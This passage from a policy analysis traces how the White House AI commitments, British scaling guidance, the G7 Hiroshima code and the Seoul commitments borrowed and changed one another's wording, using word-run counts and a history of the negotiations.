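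The British drafters also put more emphasis on thresholds that outsiders could check. After comparing Anthropic's policy with the British guidance, IAPS recommended that Anthropic and other companies define "verifiable risk thresholds". The government probably took the general idea from the circle around Anthropic and ARC Evals, then had its own staff and outside advisers work out the details. The public evidence doesn't show whether anyone consulted Anthropic's policy itself while drafting.

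### Two answers on scaling

In its press release of 27 October, the UK Government described responsible capability scaling as new, but also as something several companies were "already putting into action". This was true of Anthropic, which had published a policy with a commitment to pause. Anthropic placed its current models at the second of its safety levels, for systems that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet provide useful help with them. The third level covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic hadn't yet defined the fourth because it considered such systems too far away, so its thresholds were least developed for the most dangerous systems.

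Google DeepMind had less to report. It first described Google's AI Principles of 2018 and an internal council that reviews projects and recommends whether to proceed. Neither had been designed as a set of thresholds with safeguards attached. The company then outlined a system that it was "exploring". Before training, staff would put each frontier model in a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models. During training, they would check that the model wasn't performing much better than predicted. Afterwards, an expert committee could relax the safeguards if the evidence justified it.

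That would have covered much of the British list, and the rule about relaxing safeguards is strict, because a model would keep its original protections until the committee agreed to change them. But Google DeepMind thought the models of the time were unlikely to need such methods, and it did not promise to pause at any particular threshold. On this evidence, the government's "several" was an overstatement, unless it was counting systems that companies were still designing.

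### Misuse and training data

In July the companies had committed to having red-teamers look for possible misuse before a release. The eighth British area covers misuse after release, mainly of models that a company offers through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model on the company's own computers. Because the company keeps control of the model, it can see how people use it and cut off those who abuse it.

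The UK Government suggested filters on requests and answers, further training to reduce harmful replies, and identity checks for some customers. It also wanted companies to be ready to withdraw a model quickly or go back to an earlier version. It recognised that a filter may block a safety researcher or someone seeking support over self-harm, and that monitoring reduces privacy. It therefore recommended that companies check how often filters block harmless requests and let users appeal restrictions on their access.

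Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* is a single paragraph. It describes a team that enforced the company's rules, automatic responses to violations and human review of difficult cases. Anthropic said it would share information with governments or other laboratories if it saw sufficiently worrying violations. It also said it kept metrics on customers who broke the rules, but didn't publish any. The government had suggested that companies might report figures such as the number of users they had banned.

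The eighth area was new to the shared list of commitments, but much of the work was already familiar to the companies. Google DeepMind described Google's list of prohibited uses, a feedback button in its Bard chatbot, and teams that searched social media and the news for emerging threats. Most of this was already part of running a large internet company.

The ninth area covers the data that developers use to train models. If a company removes documents about making weapons, the model may learn less about making them. The UK Government proposed that companies collect data responsibly, audit it before training, act on what they find, and let outside experts examine it. It also warned that filtering has limits, because a capable model may work out the missing information. A company might also keep some harmful material on purpose, for instance to train a model to refuse requests about it.

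Google DeepMind's answer was narrower. Researchers who wanted to use data had to apply to a dedicated team, which arranged a review of the data's origins, content and licence. Legal, security and ethics staff contributed to the review, and the company might filter the data before use, for example to comply with the law. The company did not say that its reviewers looked for information that could make a model more dangerous, though concern about such information was the government's main reason for including the area. It also did not mention letting outsiders audit the data.

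## Which White House phrases survive in the G7 code?

The Hiroshima code covers the subjects of all eight White House commitments and keeps much more of their wording than the British document, which covers most of the subjects but rewrites nearly all of the text. Seven of the eight commitments share a run of at least six words with the matching action in the code.

### Where each commitment went

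| White House commitment | Action in the Hiroshima code | Longest run of identical words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 1. Finding and reducing risks throughout development | 27 |
| 2. Information sharing | 4. Information sharing and reporting of incidents | 4 |
| 3. Protection of model weights | 6. Security controls | 20 |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | 2. Vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment | 7 |
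| 5. Marking of AI-generated audio and images | 7. Content authentication and provenance | 16 |
| 6. Public reports | 3. Public reports | 13 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 8. Research on societal, safety and security risks | 6 |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | 9. AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8 |

Actions 5, 10 and 11 of the G7 code, which cover risk management policies, technical standards and data, don't correspond to any single White House commitment. However, the fifth commitment ends with a promise to work on standards that help users recognise AI-generated content, and action 10 includes that promise.

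The White House commitments appear in the code in the order 1, 4, 6, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, so the G7 moved only the fourth and sixth forward and kept the other six in their original order. A random shuffle of eight items would keep at least six in order only about 2% of the time. By itself, this is weak evidence that the G7 worked from the White House list, since almost anyone would put testing near the start and good causes near the end. The two moves also have a plausible reason, because the code starts with testing during development and then covers flaws found after release, where a reward for outsiders who find them belongs.

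### The list of dangers

The G7 copied most heavily from the White House in its list of dangers that testers should examine. It kept all five items but changed each one.

| Danger | Changes in the G7 version |
|---|---|
| Weapons | Adds nuclear risks and non-state actors; loses a comma |
| Cyber skills | Adds "Offensive"; "aid" becomes "enable" |
| Use of tools and other systems | Becomes a risk to health and safety; adds interference with critical infrastructure |
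| Self-replication | Adds "training other models" |
| Societal risks | Adds harm to individuals and communities, and breaches of privacy and other laws |

The White House text referred to ways AI systems could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development". The G7 inserted "including for non-state actors" after "entry", leaving two phrases in a row that begin with "for". Someone writing the sentence from scratch would probably have avoided this. The insertion does make the item more precise, because lower barriers presumably matter most for groups that can't hire a state's weapons experts.

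The G7 also changed the White House's "Bio, chemical, and radiological" to "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear", the usual official phrase. The Emerging Processes paper, published three days earlier, still left out nuclear weapons. The British and G7 drafters therefore seem to have revised this item separately, although the British government took part in both projects.

AGORA's plain-text copy of the G7 code is also missing the comma between "design" and "acquisition", so the loss was not a fault in one PDF. That copy has a slightly different opening sentence, so it probably comes from another edition.

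The G7 item on self-replication clearly comes from the White House text, though the two share no long run of identical words. The White House text mentions the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The G7 version begins awkwardly with "Risks from models of making copies of themselves" and continues with "self-replicating", still in quotation marks. The G7 code apparently replaced the opening words and changed the verbs to fit. It also added "training other models", which covers a model that produces a different system instead of a copy of itself.

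The White House commitments cover societal risks in seven words. The G7 code uses 43, including "such as the ways in which", a phrase the White House commitments had used for weapons and cyber capabilities but not for societal risks. So the G7 code follows the pattern of the older items even where it adds new material.

### Sentences on security, provenance and reporting

Outside the list, the longest passage the two texts share word for word is 20 words long and concerns employees who might steal or leak a model. Both texts say developers should set up a "robust insider threat detection program" that matches the protection of their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. The White House version had a separate measure limiting access to the weights to people whose jobs required it. The G7 code made limited access an example of what the programme might include and dropped the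 job requirement.

The copied sentence doesn't fit the code very well. In the White House text, "their" in "their most valuable intellectual property" refers to the companies mentioned in the previous sentence. In the code, the nearest mention of organizations is two sentences back. The standard also assumes that the organization is a business, but the code is meant for universities and public bodies too, and some of them may have no trade secrets to compare with model weights.

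A nearby sentence has a similar problem. The White House wrote that its commitment "requires storing and working with the weights" in a secure environment. The G7 asked organizations to have "measures to require storing and working with the model weights" in such an environment. "Require" made sense when its subject was a commitment. Read literally, the G7 wording asks for measures that make people store and work with the weights, when the point was to make people do so securely.

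The White House commitments and the G7 code share 16 words in a row on provenance. Both say that the data attached to a piece of content should identify the service or model that created it, but need not identify the user. The White House text exempts "any identifying user information", which the G7 shortened to "user information".

Public reports should also cover "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use", a 13-word phrase that is identical in both texts. This means developers should describe weaknesses that affect what people should use a model for. For example, a model that often makes arithmetic mistakes might need a warning about financial work.

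Just before this passage, the White House commitments include reports for "all new significant model public releases". The G7 code shortened this to "all new significant releases", which is easier to read but keeps the unusual order "new significant" instead of "significant new".

The G7 code keeps the White House phrase "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" in its passage on the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, but changes "incent" to "incentivize". It also includes users among the people who might report a flaw, and omits the option of adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.

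None of the four longest runs contains a promise. The cyber and performance passages are items in lists, the insider-threat passage begins with "establishing", and the sentence on provenance already used "should" in the White House text. A drafter turning a company pledge into government guidance could therefore keep all four unchanged. The main verbs of the commitments, such as "will treat" and "commit to publish", had to change, and the words around them often changed too.

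### Changes of substance

In the White House text, companies would report the results of adversarial testing done to evaluate a model's "fitness for deployment". The G7 called the testing red-teaming and wrote "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". The new wording also covers steps that a developer might not call deployment, such as handing a model to another firm that builds a product with it, or publishing the weights without offering any service of its own. The code often mentions "placement on the market", a term from European product law, alongside deployment, so the G7 may have wanted one phrase that covered both. It did not publish a reason.

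The fifth commitment changed more. The White House promise on watermarks and provenance covered only "audio or visual content", while the seventh G7 action covers AI-generated content in general, including text. The G7 also replaced the exceptions for older systems and obviously artificial content with a general condition, "where technically feasible".

The eighth White House commitment was to build AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", which the code changes to "the world's greatest challenges". The White House's examples were climate change, cancer and cyber threats. The G7 chose the climate crisis, global health and education, and tied them to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The code also replaces "citizens" with "individuals and communities" in the promise to help people understand AI, but it keeps the list of what they should understand, the "nature, capabilities,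 limitations, and impact" of the technology.

Many of the deletions made the text less American and less commercial, as one would expect when an American company pledge is adapted for seven countries and the EU. The code drops the references to the NIST framework, the US government and national security, and the remark that red-teaming is essential for "building successful products". It uses "organizations" throughout, never "companies", and "advanced" AI where the White House sometimes wrote "frontier".

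### Company promises in a government code

The G7 wrote most of the code as advice. The eleven actions use "should" 29 times and "encouraged" eight times. But in four sentences organizations "commit" to something, a fifth contains "a commitment", and a sixth begins "Organizations making these commitments".

The sixth phrase, "companies making this commitment", is the strongest evidence that the White House text was not fully adapted for the G7 code. The White House used it ten times. One of those uses comes just after the list of dangers, in a sentence on safety research that ends with making AI systems more robust "against misuse". The G7 sentence on the same subject also ends "against misuse", and it follows the longer G7 list with one new sentence in between. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that companies have not signed on to the G7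 code in the way they did to some national commitments. The phrase therefore fits the code poorly.

Action 8, on research, appears to contain two drafts of the same sentence. The first begins, "This includes conducting, collaborating on and investing in research", and then mentions AI safety and security. The second begins "Organizations commit to" and then repeats 15 words of the first. It includes protecting children, which was part of the seventh White House commitment. The sentence after it ends with another White House idea, that managing the risks allows people to realise AI's benefits. Someone probably combined a passage written as guidance with one written as a pledge and did not remove the repetition.

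Some uses of "commit" in the G7 code do not come directly from the White House text. Two of them, on working with "relevant actors across sectors" and on managing vulnerabilities, have no similar sentence there. In a third, the G7 wrote that organizations "commit to devote attention" to the listed dangers, where the White House had written that companies "will ensure" it. One explanation is that an earlier draft of the code was a pledge, so people adding new material wrote it as a pledge too. A later editor would then have changed most of the verbs but missed a few.

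Another possible explanation is that people used the word "commitment" loosely. The European Commission described the G7 principles as including "commitments to mitigate risks and misuse", and Inflection AI called the code "a set of clear commitments". A G7 official could have written "organizations commit" without having the White House document at hand. Loose usage could explain the four isolated uses of the verb, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the refrain, which appears in the same place as in the White House text and introduces the same subject.

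### How much of the wording is shared?

A rough measure of shared wording is the number of words in the eleven actions that fall within a run of six or more words also found in the White House commitments. The count below ignores capitals and punctuation, treats a hyphenated word as one word, and ends a run at the end of a paragraph or list item.

By this method, the G7 code shares 163 of its about 1,940 words, or 8%, with the White House commitments, in 16 runs of six words or more. Lowering the minimum to five words adds nine runs and raises the share to about 11%. About 13% of the White House commitments' text reappears in the G7 code in runs of six words or more.

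These percentages leave out close paraphrases, including the whole item on self-replication, because a single changed word can break a run. But they do show that most of the code is not copied from the White House text. Almost half of the shared words (78 of 163) are in the list of dangers.

Official documents about AI probably wouldn't share this much wording by accident. The code's introduction and actions 5 and 11, which have no matching White House commitment, share no run of six words with the commitments. These parts total about 770 words and use the same official style and often the same vocabulary. If shared runs were as frequent there as in the actions as a whole, they would account for about 65 of those words.

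Action 4 is some evidence against another objection, that two texts on the same subject will use the same sentences. It covers information sharing, as the second commitment does, and the two have several short phrases in common, including "establish or join" and "develop, advance, and adopt". But their longest shared run is only four words, so the drafters evidently rewrote this passage.

Published comparisons have looked at content instead of wording. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) compared the code's actions with AI laws and guidance from Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, including the White House commitments, and found significant overlap with all of them. An earlier version, CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, came to the same conclusion. Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments, funded that version.

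Even if the code overlaps with every member's documents, its resemblance to the American one may still be notable, because documents can share topics much more easily than wording. Some of the documents in the comparison are also later than the code. Japan's guidelines for business, for example, date from April 2024 and took in the G7 principles directly, so the influence ran from the G7 to Japan. Canada's voluntary code came out in September 2023, early enough to influence the G7, but its structure is quite unlike the order that the White House and G7 texts share. Habuka and Socol de la Osa list six broad headings for it, such as accountability and human oversight.

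*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) also considers the two texts together, but only to ask what they require developers to disclose, and when.

### Did someone edit the White House text directly?

Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, acknowledged the connection soon after the code appeared. In his *Statement for the Record* (Fick, 2023), he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 November that the code "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments" and that the G7 had produced it "with strong U.S. engagement".

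The U.S. State Department made a similar claim in its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (May 2024). In the chapter on AI, which also circulates online as *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, the department said the United States had "internationalized and expanded on" the commitments through the G7.

Both statements come from a government that wanted credit for leading the world on AI. Fick was telling senators why American leadership mattered, so he had a reason to emphasize his country's role. But he was in a good position to know, and the shared wording supports his account. His statement is better evidence than the similar remark from Inflection, an outside company. It also makes it less likely that a common source fully explains the shared wording, since he said the G7 drew on the commitments themselves. He did not say who had drafted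 the code or which sentences came from the commitments.

The European Commission described the process differently, saying that the EU and the other G7 members had developed the Guiding Principles together and that the code was based on them. The two accounts are compatible, because the principles could have provided the eleven headings while some of the detail under them came from the White House text. The cyber sentence must have reached the code in some such way, since neither published version of the principles contains it.

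The White House wording, or a very close draft of it, was almost certainly a source for the code. It is less certain that someone edited the White House sentences directly, but this is the best explanation for the inserted phrase on non-state actors, the leftover verb "require" and the half-converted pledge. A person who had only read the commitments and then written new guidance would have been unlikely to leave such traces.

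Whoever did the editing may have been working on an earlier document, though, rather than the code itself. The American delegation could have turned the commitments into a proposal for the G7, which other delegations then revised without reading the original commitments. The copied phrases would look much the same in that case. Such a proposal would also help to explain why sentences with no White House counterpart use the word "commit", but none is public.

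We also cannot tell whether the drafters used the July text or the version that eight more companies signed in September, because both contain all of the shared passages. The September additions, on privacy laws, contracts and the different roles of companies, do not reappear word for word in the code. One addition bears a faint resemblance to it. In September the companies agreed to consider the listed dangers "where relevant" to the model and its use, and the G7 code has "as appropriate" in the same place. But the code uses "as appropriate", "where appropriate" or something similar more than a dozen times in its eleven actions, so this is weak evidence that the drafters used the September text.

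## How was the G7 code negotiated, and what did the negotiators add?

More than 90% of the words in the Hiroshima code's eleven actions are outside the sequences of words it shares with the White House commitments. The G7 governments agreed on those words between the Hiroshima summit in May 2023 and the end of October. They published two interim texts, on 7 September and 13 October, so we can date many of the additions to within a few weeks, but it is much harder to tell which government asked for them.

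### From the summit to the September list

At the summit, the leaders chose generative AI as the subject and decided who would work on it, but they did not agree on any principles. RTÉ reported that a new working group would cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.

Progress was slow at first. Japan, which held the G7 presidency, gave the other members until 12 July to say what framework they wanted. That day, Table.Media's *International rules for AI* (2023) reported, citing information from Brussels, that the White House had found the process too slow and was pursuing its own initiative. The White House announced the company commitments nine days later. One report from unnamed sources doesn't prove that impatience with the G7 was the reason, and the White House had been meeting the companies since May. Either way, the Americans had a finished text while the G7 still had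 none.

In July and August the OECD compiled a report on the risks that most concerned G7 members. These risks included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and fairness, all of which appear among the G7's later additions.

The digital ministers met by video on 7 September. The meeting lasted an hour (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting*, 2023), so officials must have done the drafting beforehand. In their statement, the ministers promised a code of conduct and listed ten principles that the code "could include" (G7, 2023). Each principle is a single line, and their subjects follow the same order as the first ten actions in the final code.

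The ministers' list also contains some White House wording. The third item has "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The introduction uses the White House phrase "society's greatest challenges", while the ninth item has the G7's replacement, "the world's greatest challenges". The White House wording must have come from the July text or from an unpublished draft, because the second group of companies signed the revised commitments on 12 September, five days after the ministers met.

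The list has no item on data. The ministers said only that they would continue to consider copyright and data protection.

### The October draft

The eleventh principle, on data, first appears in the draft of 13 October. A timeline in *広島AIプロセスの検討状況と今後の進め方* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, seems to show that the draft was agreed at an informal meeting in Kyoto on 9 October, though its layout is ambiguous. The law firm Wiggin's summary, *European Commission invites views on G7 Guiding Principles on artificial intelligence* (2023), dates the eleven principles to September, probably because Wiggin confused them with the ministers' ten.

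In the draft, the G7 also put explanatory text under each heading and added the passages on human rights and a promise to work on monitoring. It broadened the first heading from the period before deployment to all of development, added "incidents and patterns of misuse" to the vulnerabilities in the second, and added incident reporting to the fourth. In the eighth, on research, it replaced "environmental" risks with "security" risks.

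### How much could a one-week survey change?

The European Commission opened its survey on the draft the same day and closed it at 13:00 Brussels time on 20 October. Respondents rated each principle from 1 to 5, chose among ways of monitoring companies, and could suggest changes in up to 3,000 characters. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2023) submitted its answers at 12:44 on the last day.

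The survey had little direct influence on the text. According to the form, the results would inform the EU's position in the G7 talks, so a respondent had to persuade the Commission, which then had to persuade seven governments. Ten days remained before the announcement on 30 October, but the governments settled the text sooner. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reported that they reached agreement while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting the United States. The Commission asked only about the principles and did not publish a draft of the code, so the public could not comment on the list of dangers that the G7 took from the White House.

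The draft and final principles differ as follows.

| Passage | Draft, 13 October | Final, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "advanced AI systems" | "the most advanced AI systems" |
| Unacceptable systems | Include those that "violate human rights" | These words removed |
| States' human rights duties | To "ensure" full respect | To "promote" full respect |
| 1. Testing | For robustness, safety and security | For trustworthiness, safety and security |
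| 2. Monitoring after release | As appropriate | Also "commensurate to the level of risk" |
| 3. Public reports | For transparency | Also for accountability |
| 4. Information sharing | Risks, capabilities, attempts to evade safeguards | Adds evaluation reports |
| 5. Governance | Processes throughout the life of a system | The same, "where feasible" |
| 6. Security | Weights, algorithms and servers | Adds datasets |
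| 7. Marking AI content | No general exception; no user information | "Where technically feasible"; user information optional |
| 8. Research | Safety and security | Adds trust |
| 9. World challenges | | Unchanged |
| 10. Standards | "Where appropriate" appears twice by mistake | Repetition removed |
| 11. Data | "data input controls and audits" | Measures on data, with protections for personal data and intellectual property |

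Six of the eleven headings are identical in the two versions, and two others have only small corrections. The G7 made real changes to the other three, which cover data, public reports and marking AI content.

One change brought the text closer to the White House commitments. The draft required data identifying the origin of AI content to do so "without including user information". The final text replaced this ban with the White House position that the data "need not include" such information. Someone may have gone back to the American text in the last two weeks, but a delegation that found the ban too strict could have chosen the same common phrase independently.

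The G7 also seems to have edited the principles and the code separately, although it issued them on the same day. In the final principles, it changed "ensure" to "promote" in the sentence on states' human rights duties. In the code, it kept "ensure" in that sentence but changed "enable criminal misuse" to "promote criminal misuse". A single editor working on both would probably have made the same changes in each.

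The survey's influence on the code is hard to find. Replying for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, Shrishak (2023) asked the G7 to make its warning against systems that violate human rights a separate principle. The G7 left the warning in the introduction and removed the reference to violating human rights, although it still called systems that pose substantial risks to human rights unacceptable. Shrishak also wanted companies to withdraw systems they couldn't make safe and to report near misses, but the G7 adopted neither proposal.

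In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, written for the campaign group Connected by Data, Davies asked for labels on AI systems to be the default, with any exceptions spelled out. The G7 kept "where possible and appropriate" for labels and added an exception for watermarks. Davies also wanted work on global problems to start from an understanding of those problems. The code comes closer to this request, as it asks organisations to identify priorities with civil society and community groups.

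EY asked for definitions of several terms, including "audit". The G7 removed that word instead of defining it.

Three replies are too few to show that the survey had no effect. The European Commission said the principles were "informed by the results", and companies or trade groups may have asked for the phrases about feasibility and proportionate risk. But a reader could not tell from the final text that a survey had taken place.

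Other consultations came later still. Japan collected comments on the draft from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*. The G7 published the final version six days before that consultation closed, but the comments could still help with a broader framework, due in December, for all organisations involved with AI. The US State and Commerce Departments and the Patent and Trademark Office also asked for comments, according to Jones Day's *Draft Principles On Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023).

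### Did the UK supply "data input controls and audits"?

The eleventh heading in the October draft has the same five words as the ninth area in the UK request. The ministers' list of 7 September has nothing like them, so they entered the G7 text in the following five weeks, when Donelan was asking companies for their policies.

The earliest dated use is on the British side, in Anthropic's answers of 5 October, eight days before the G7 draft became public. Those answers presumably followed the headings in the government's questions. Anthropic wrote "audit" in the singular, but so did Covington (2023) when it summarised the G7 draft, so the singular doesn't show which text came first.

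The explanation under the draft heading also fits the UK's approach. It covers personal data, copyrighted material and "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities", the last of which was the UK's main reason for asking about training data.

Google DeepMind's headings share two phrases with the October draft, one on patterns of misuse and one on research. Both are also missing from the ministers' list. If the company took them from Donelan's letter rather than from the G7, three of the G7's changes that autumn have British parallels.

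The UK could also have borrowed from the G7. British officials belonged to the G7 working group and could have put phrases from its unpublished drafts into their questions for companies. The ministers had already said they would consider copyright and data protection, so the code would probably have included an item on data whatever the UK did. The EU is another possible source, since it had discussed audits in its own plans for a code and was writing rules on training datasets into the AI Act. That explains an interest in the subject, but not why the British were using the same five words by early October.

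The UK is therefore the most likely source, though not by a wide margin. It is safer to say that British officials carried the phrase between the two projects, in one direction or the other.

If the phrase came from the UK, the UK couldn't keep it in the text. By 30 October the G7 had removed "controls" and "audits" from the heading and the reference to harmful capabilities from the explanation. Under that heading, the principles kept only advice on data quality and bias, support for transparency about training data, and a reminder to obey the law. The UK kept the original heading and its concern with dangerous capabilities in the Emerging Processes paper, published on 27 October.

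### What else did the G7 add?

The final version of action 11 in the code is longer than the principle and includes possible measures, such as using training methods that protect privacy and testing whether a system reveals confidential information. The G7 had reduced copyright to the words "intellectual property" in the principle's heading, but the code mentions it again, and organisations are "encouraged" to respect it. Under the principle, organisations "should" support transparency about training data, but the code lists this as only one of several possible measures.

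Action 5, on governance and risk management policies, was already in the September list. Under it, organisations should write down how they identify and reduce risks, publish their policies and train their staff to follow them. These include privacy policies for what users type into a system and for what it produces. In the code, the G7 added a paragraph on accountability above the one from the principles, so the same advice appears twice. The UK, which helped to negotiate the code, also wanted companies to publish their policies, but the most ambitious part of its list, risk thresholds and preparation for a pause, was left out of the code.

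The White House commitments mentioned standards under information sharing and AI-generated content. The G7 made international technical standards a separate action, and its code lists testing, cybersecurity and public reporting among their uses. The September list had called for "alignment with" recognised standards, which the G7 softened in October to adoption "where appropriate". The EU had a practical interest in standards because companies can show they meet the AI Act's requirements by following certain European standards. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024) suggests that shared technical standards might eventually reduce the differences between countries that politicians couldn't resolve. But the US also had its own standards agency and framework to promote, so an interest in standards doesn't show who wrote the action.

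The passages on human rights have clearer sources. The G7 referred companies to the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. The ministers also credited an OECD recommendation for the idea of "human-centric and trustworthy AI". The G7 then included these concerns in individual actions in the code, under which testers should look for threats to democratic values, public reports should cover risks to human rights, and research should help to protect both. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, described the texts as "reflecting EU values" but didn't credit the EU with any particular passage.

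The negotiators also added the last of the seven dangers in action 1, a chain reaction whose effects could reach "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". For example, an AI failure that cut off a city's electricity could also stop its trains and close its hospitals. In the next sentence, organisations are asked to work with others on such "systemic risks". The danger is in neither version of the principles, and no government has been publicly linked to it. "Domain activity" isn't normal English, but *domaine d'activité* is the ordinary French for a field of activity, so the sentence may have started in French. If so, it could have come from France, Canada or the Commission.

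### Washington, Brussels and Tokyo

The best account of the diplomacy, *Inside global battle for AI* (Scott, Volpicelli and colleagues, 2024), describes rival pitches at the Kyoto meeting in October by Věra Jourová, who had recently taken charge of the EU's digital policy, and Nathaniel Fick of the US State Department. Jourová promoted the AI Act, with its bans and fines, while Fick argued for voluntary commitments and existing laws. An official from a G7 country said that Jourová dismissed the American approach because it wasn't binding, and two people who met Fick said he criticised the European law as a burden on business. An unnamed Western diplomat said the US wasn't going to let the EU get its way.

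This was mainly an argument about which laws other countries should adopt, and only indirectly about the code's wording. Schildkraut and Millar addressed the wording more directly, writing that the EU had "reportedly" wanted the code to follow the AI Act's requirements and the US had resisted. They gave no source, but the outcome fits their account. The code has none of the Act's legal obligations, but it uses the term "technical documentation" three times. That term refers to one of the Act's main requirements and appears in neither version of the principles, so the EU, or someone familiar with its law, seems to have got some of the Act's vocabulary into the code.

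The governments handled the larger disagreement with wording that both sides could accept. In September the ministers wrote that countries might use laws, voluntary commitments or a combination. By October the text referred more vaguely to countries taking "their own unique approaches". The G7 also presented the code as guidance for the period while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, which Jourová could read as a promise of legislation and the Americans as a promise of more guidance. According to Foo (2023) of Reuters, Jourová called the code a bridge until regulation was in place.

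Foo grouped Japan with the US as preferring a lighter approach than the EU. Otherwise Japan appears in these accounts mostly as the chair, collecting opinions and hosting meetings, so it is hard to tell what Japan wanted particular sentences to say.

Monitoring was unsettled, although the press reported no open dispute about it. The Commission's survey offered four options: an international organisation, national organisations, self-assessment, or "no monitoring". EY wanted self-assessment backed by outside checks in high-risk cases, and also recommended independent certification, a service that firms like EY could expect to sell. Shrishak wanted national and international monitors that published regular reports. The G7 put off the choice by promising, in both the draft and the final code, to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools. This committed governments to more discussion without requiring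 companies to accept any checks.

CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024) reports that members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act said the code had directly inspired some sections of it, although the Commission had insisted during the negotiations that the principles would have no effect on the Act. The Japanese government funded the paper and had good reason to welcome that finding, but the finished law supports it. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, credits "international approaches" and repeats most of the code's list of dangers, including the chain reaction, with the same comma missing between "design" and "acquisition".

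### From code to questionnaire

CSIS also thought the eleven actions needed more detail before developers could sign up to them or carry them out. G7 ministers took up the problem in March 2024, when they met in Trento under Italy's presidency and returned to the question of monitoring. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* describes how the governments asked the OECD for ways to monitor organisations that chose to apply the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched the finished reporting framework in 2025.

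The framework turns the code's advice into questions. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* explains that the questions follow the code's eleven actions and that organisations answer by describing their own practices and policies. Where the code advises companies to have a process for reporting incidents, for example, they now describe that process. The answers use a common format so that readers can compare companies, much as the UK had hoped they would compare the policies published before Bletchley.

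The framework is the closest of the four answers in the Commission's survey to self-assessment. Organisations choose whether to take part and supply the information themselves, and the OECD's description mentions no outside audit. Seventeen organisations joined the task force that advised on the framework, including six of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 (all except Inflection). Some of the code's wording came from those commitments, so the same companies also helped shape the questions about whether they were following the code.

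## How was the Seoul text put together from the earlier ones?

After the Bletchley summit, the UK and South Korea sought a larger group of companies to sign a common text. One long sentence near the beginning of that text lists eight "current best practices", which are the eight White House commitments shortened to their headings. Most of the rest is eight numbered paragraphs on risk thresholds, which develop the British idea of responsible capability scaling.

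### Eight headings in one sentence

The list in the UK Government's text has 107 words. The White House headings have 158, and the explanations under them add roughly a thousand more. The Seoul drafters took nothing from the explanations.

| White House heading | What the Seoul drafters cut or changed | Longest identical run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Replaced the topics with "severe and novel threats" | 5 |
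| 2. Information sharing | Cut who shares and what they share | 4 |
| 3. Protection of model weights | Nothing | 14 |
| 4. Discovery of flaws by outsiders | Changed "incent" to "incentivize" | 8 |
| 5. Marking of AI-generated audio and images | Cut provenance and watermarking | 16 |
| 6. Public reports | Cut societal risks, fairness and bias | 14 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Cut bias, discrimination and privacy | 7 |
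| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Changed "society's" to "the world's" | 5 |

Of the 107 words, 59 (55%) are in runs of six or more words that also appear in the White House commitments. The figure for the eleven G7 actions was 8%. Given this overlap and the matching order, copying is about as certain as it can be without an admission.

Someone probably made the Seoul list by editing the White House headings. In the Seoul text, the companies promise to implement best practices, "including" red-teaming, and then "to work toward information sharing", which doesn't fit the sentence. The full series is one noun followed by seven infinitives. The first White House heading begins "Commit to internal and external red-teaming", while the other seven begin with the promised action (work, invest, report and so on). Removing "Commit to" from the first and putting "to" in front of the others produces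 exactly the series in the Seoul text.

The spelling is mixed too. The Seoul text uses the British spellings "organisations" and "behaviours" but spells "prioritize" with a z, as the White House heading does. The UK Government's heading for the same subject, seven months before Seoul, was "Prioritising research on risks posed by AI".

In the second White House commitment, companies promised to join a forum where they could develop and adopt "best practices for frontier AI safety". In May 2024, the Seoul text used the label "current best practices" for the White House commitments themselves.

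Nine of the first 16 Seoul companies had already signed in Washington, including all seven from July, plus Cohere and IBM from the second group. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists both groups. These nine repeated a promise when they "affirmed" the practices. The other seven (G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai) were not among the White House signatories. They agreed to the headings without the explanations, so their promise to red-team their models did not include the list of dangers that testers should examine.

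The list is also outside the numbered paragraphs, and the commitment to public transparency in paragraph VII covers only paragraphs I to VI. A company can therefore report fully on its thresholds without saying how users can recognise its AI-generated images.

### What did the shortening remove?

The words "watermarking" and "provenance" appear nowhere in the Seoul text. The fifth item keeps the aim that users should be able to tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated, but it no longer mentions a method, so a visible label might be enough. It also drops the exceptions that the White House text had attached to this promise, such as the one for the default voices of AI assistants.

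The Seoul text also drops bias, discrimination, fairness and privacy. Its seventh item, on research, keeps the phrase "societal risks" but gives no examples. The G7, by contrast, had expanded these subjects the previous autumn.

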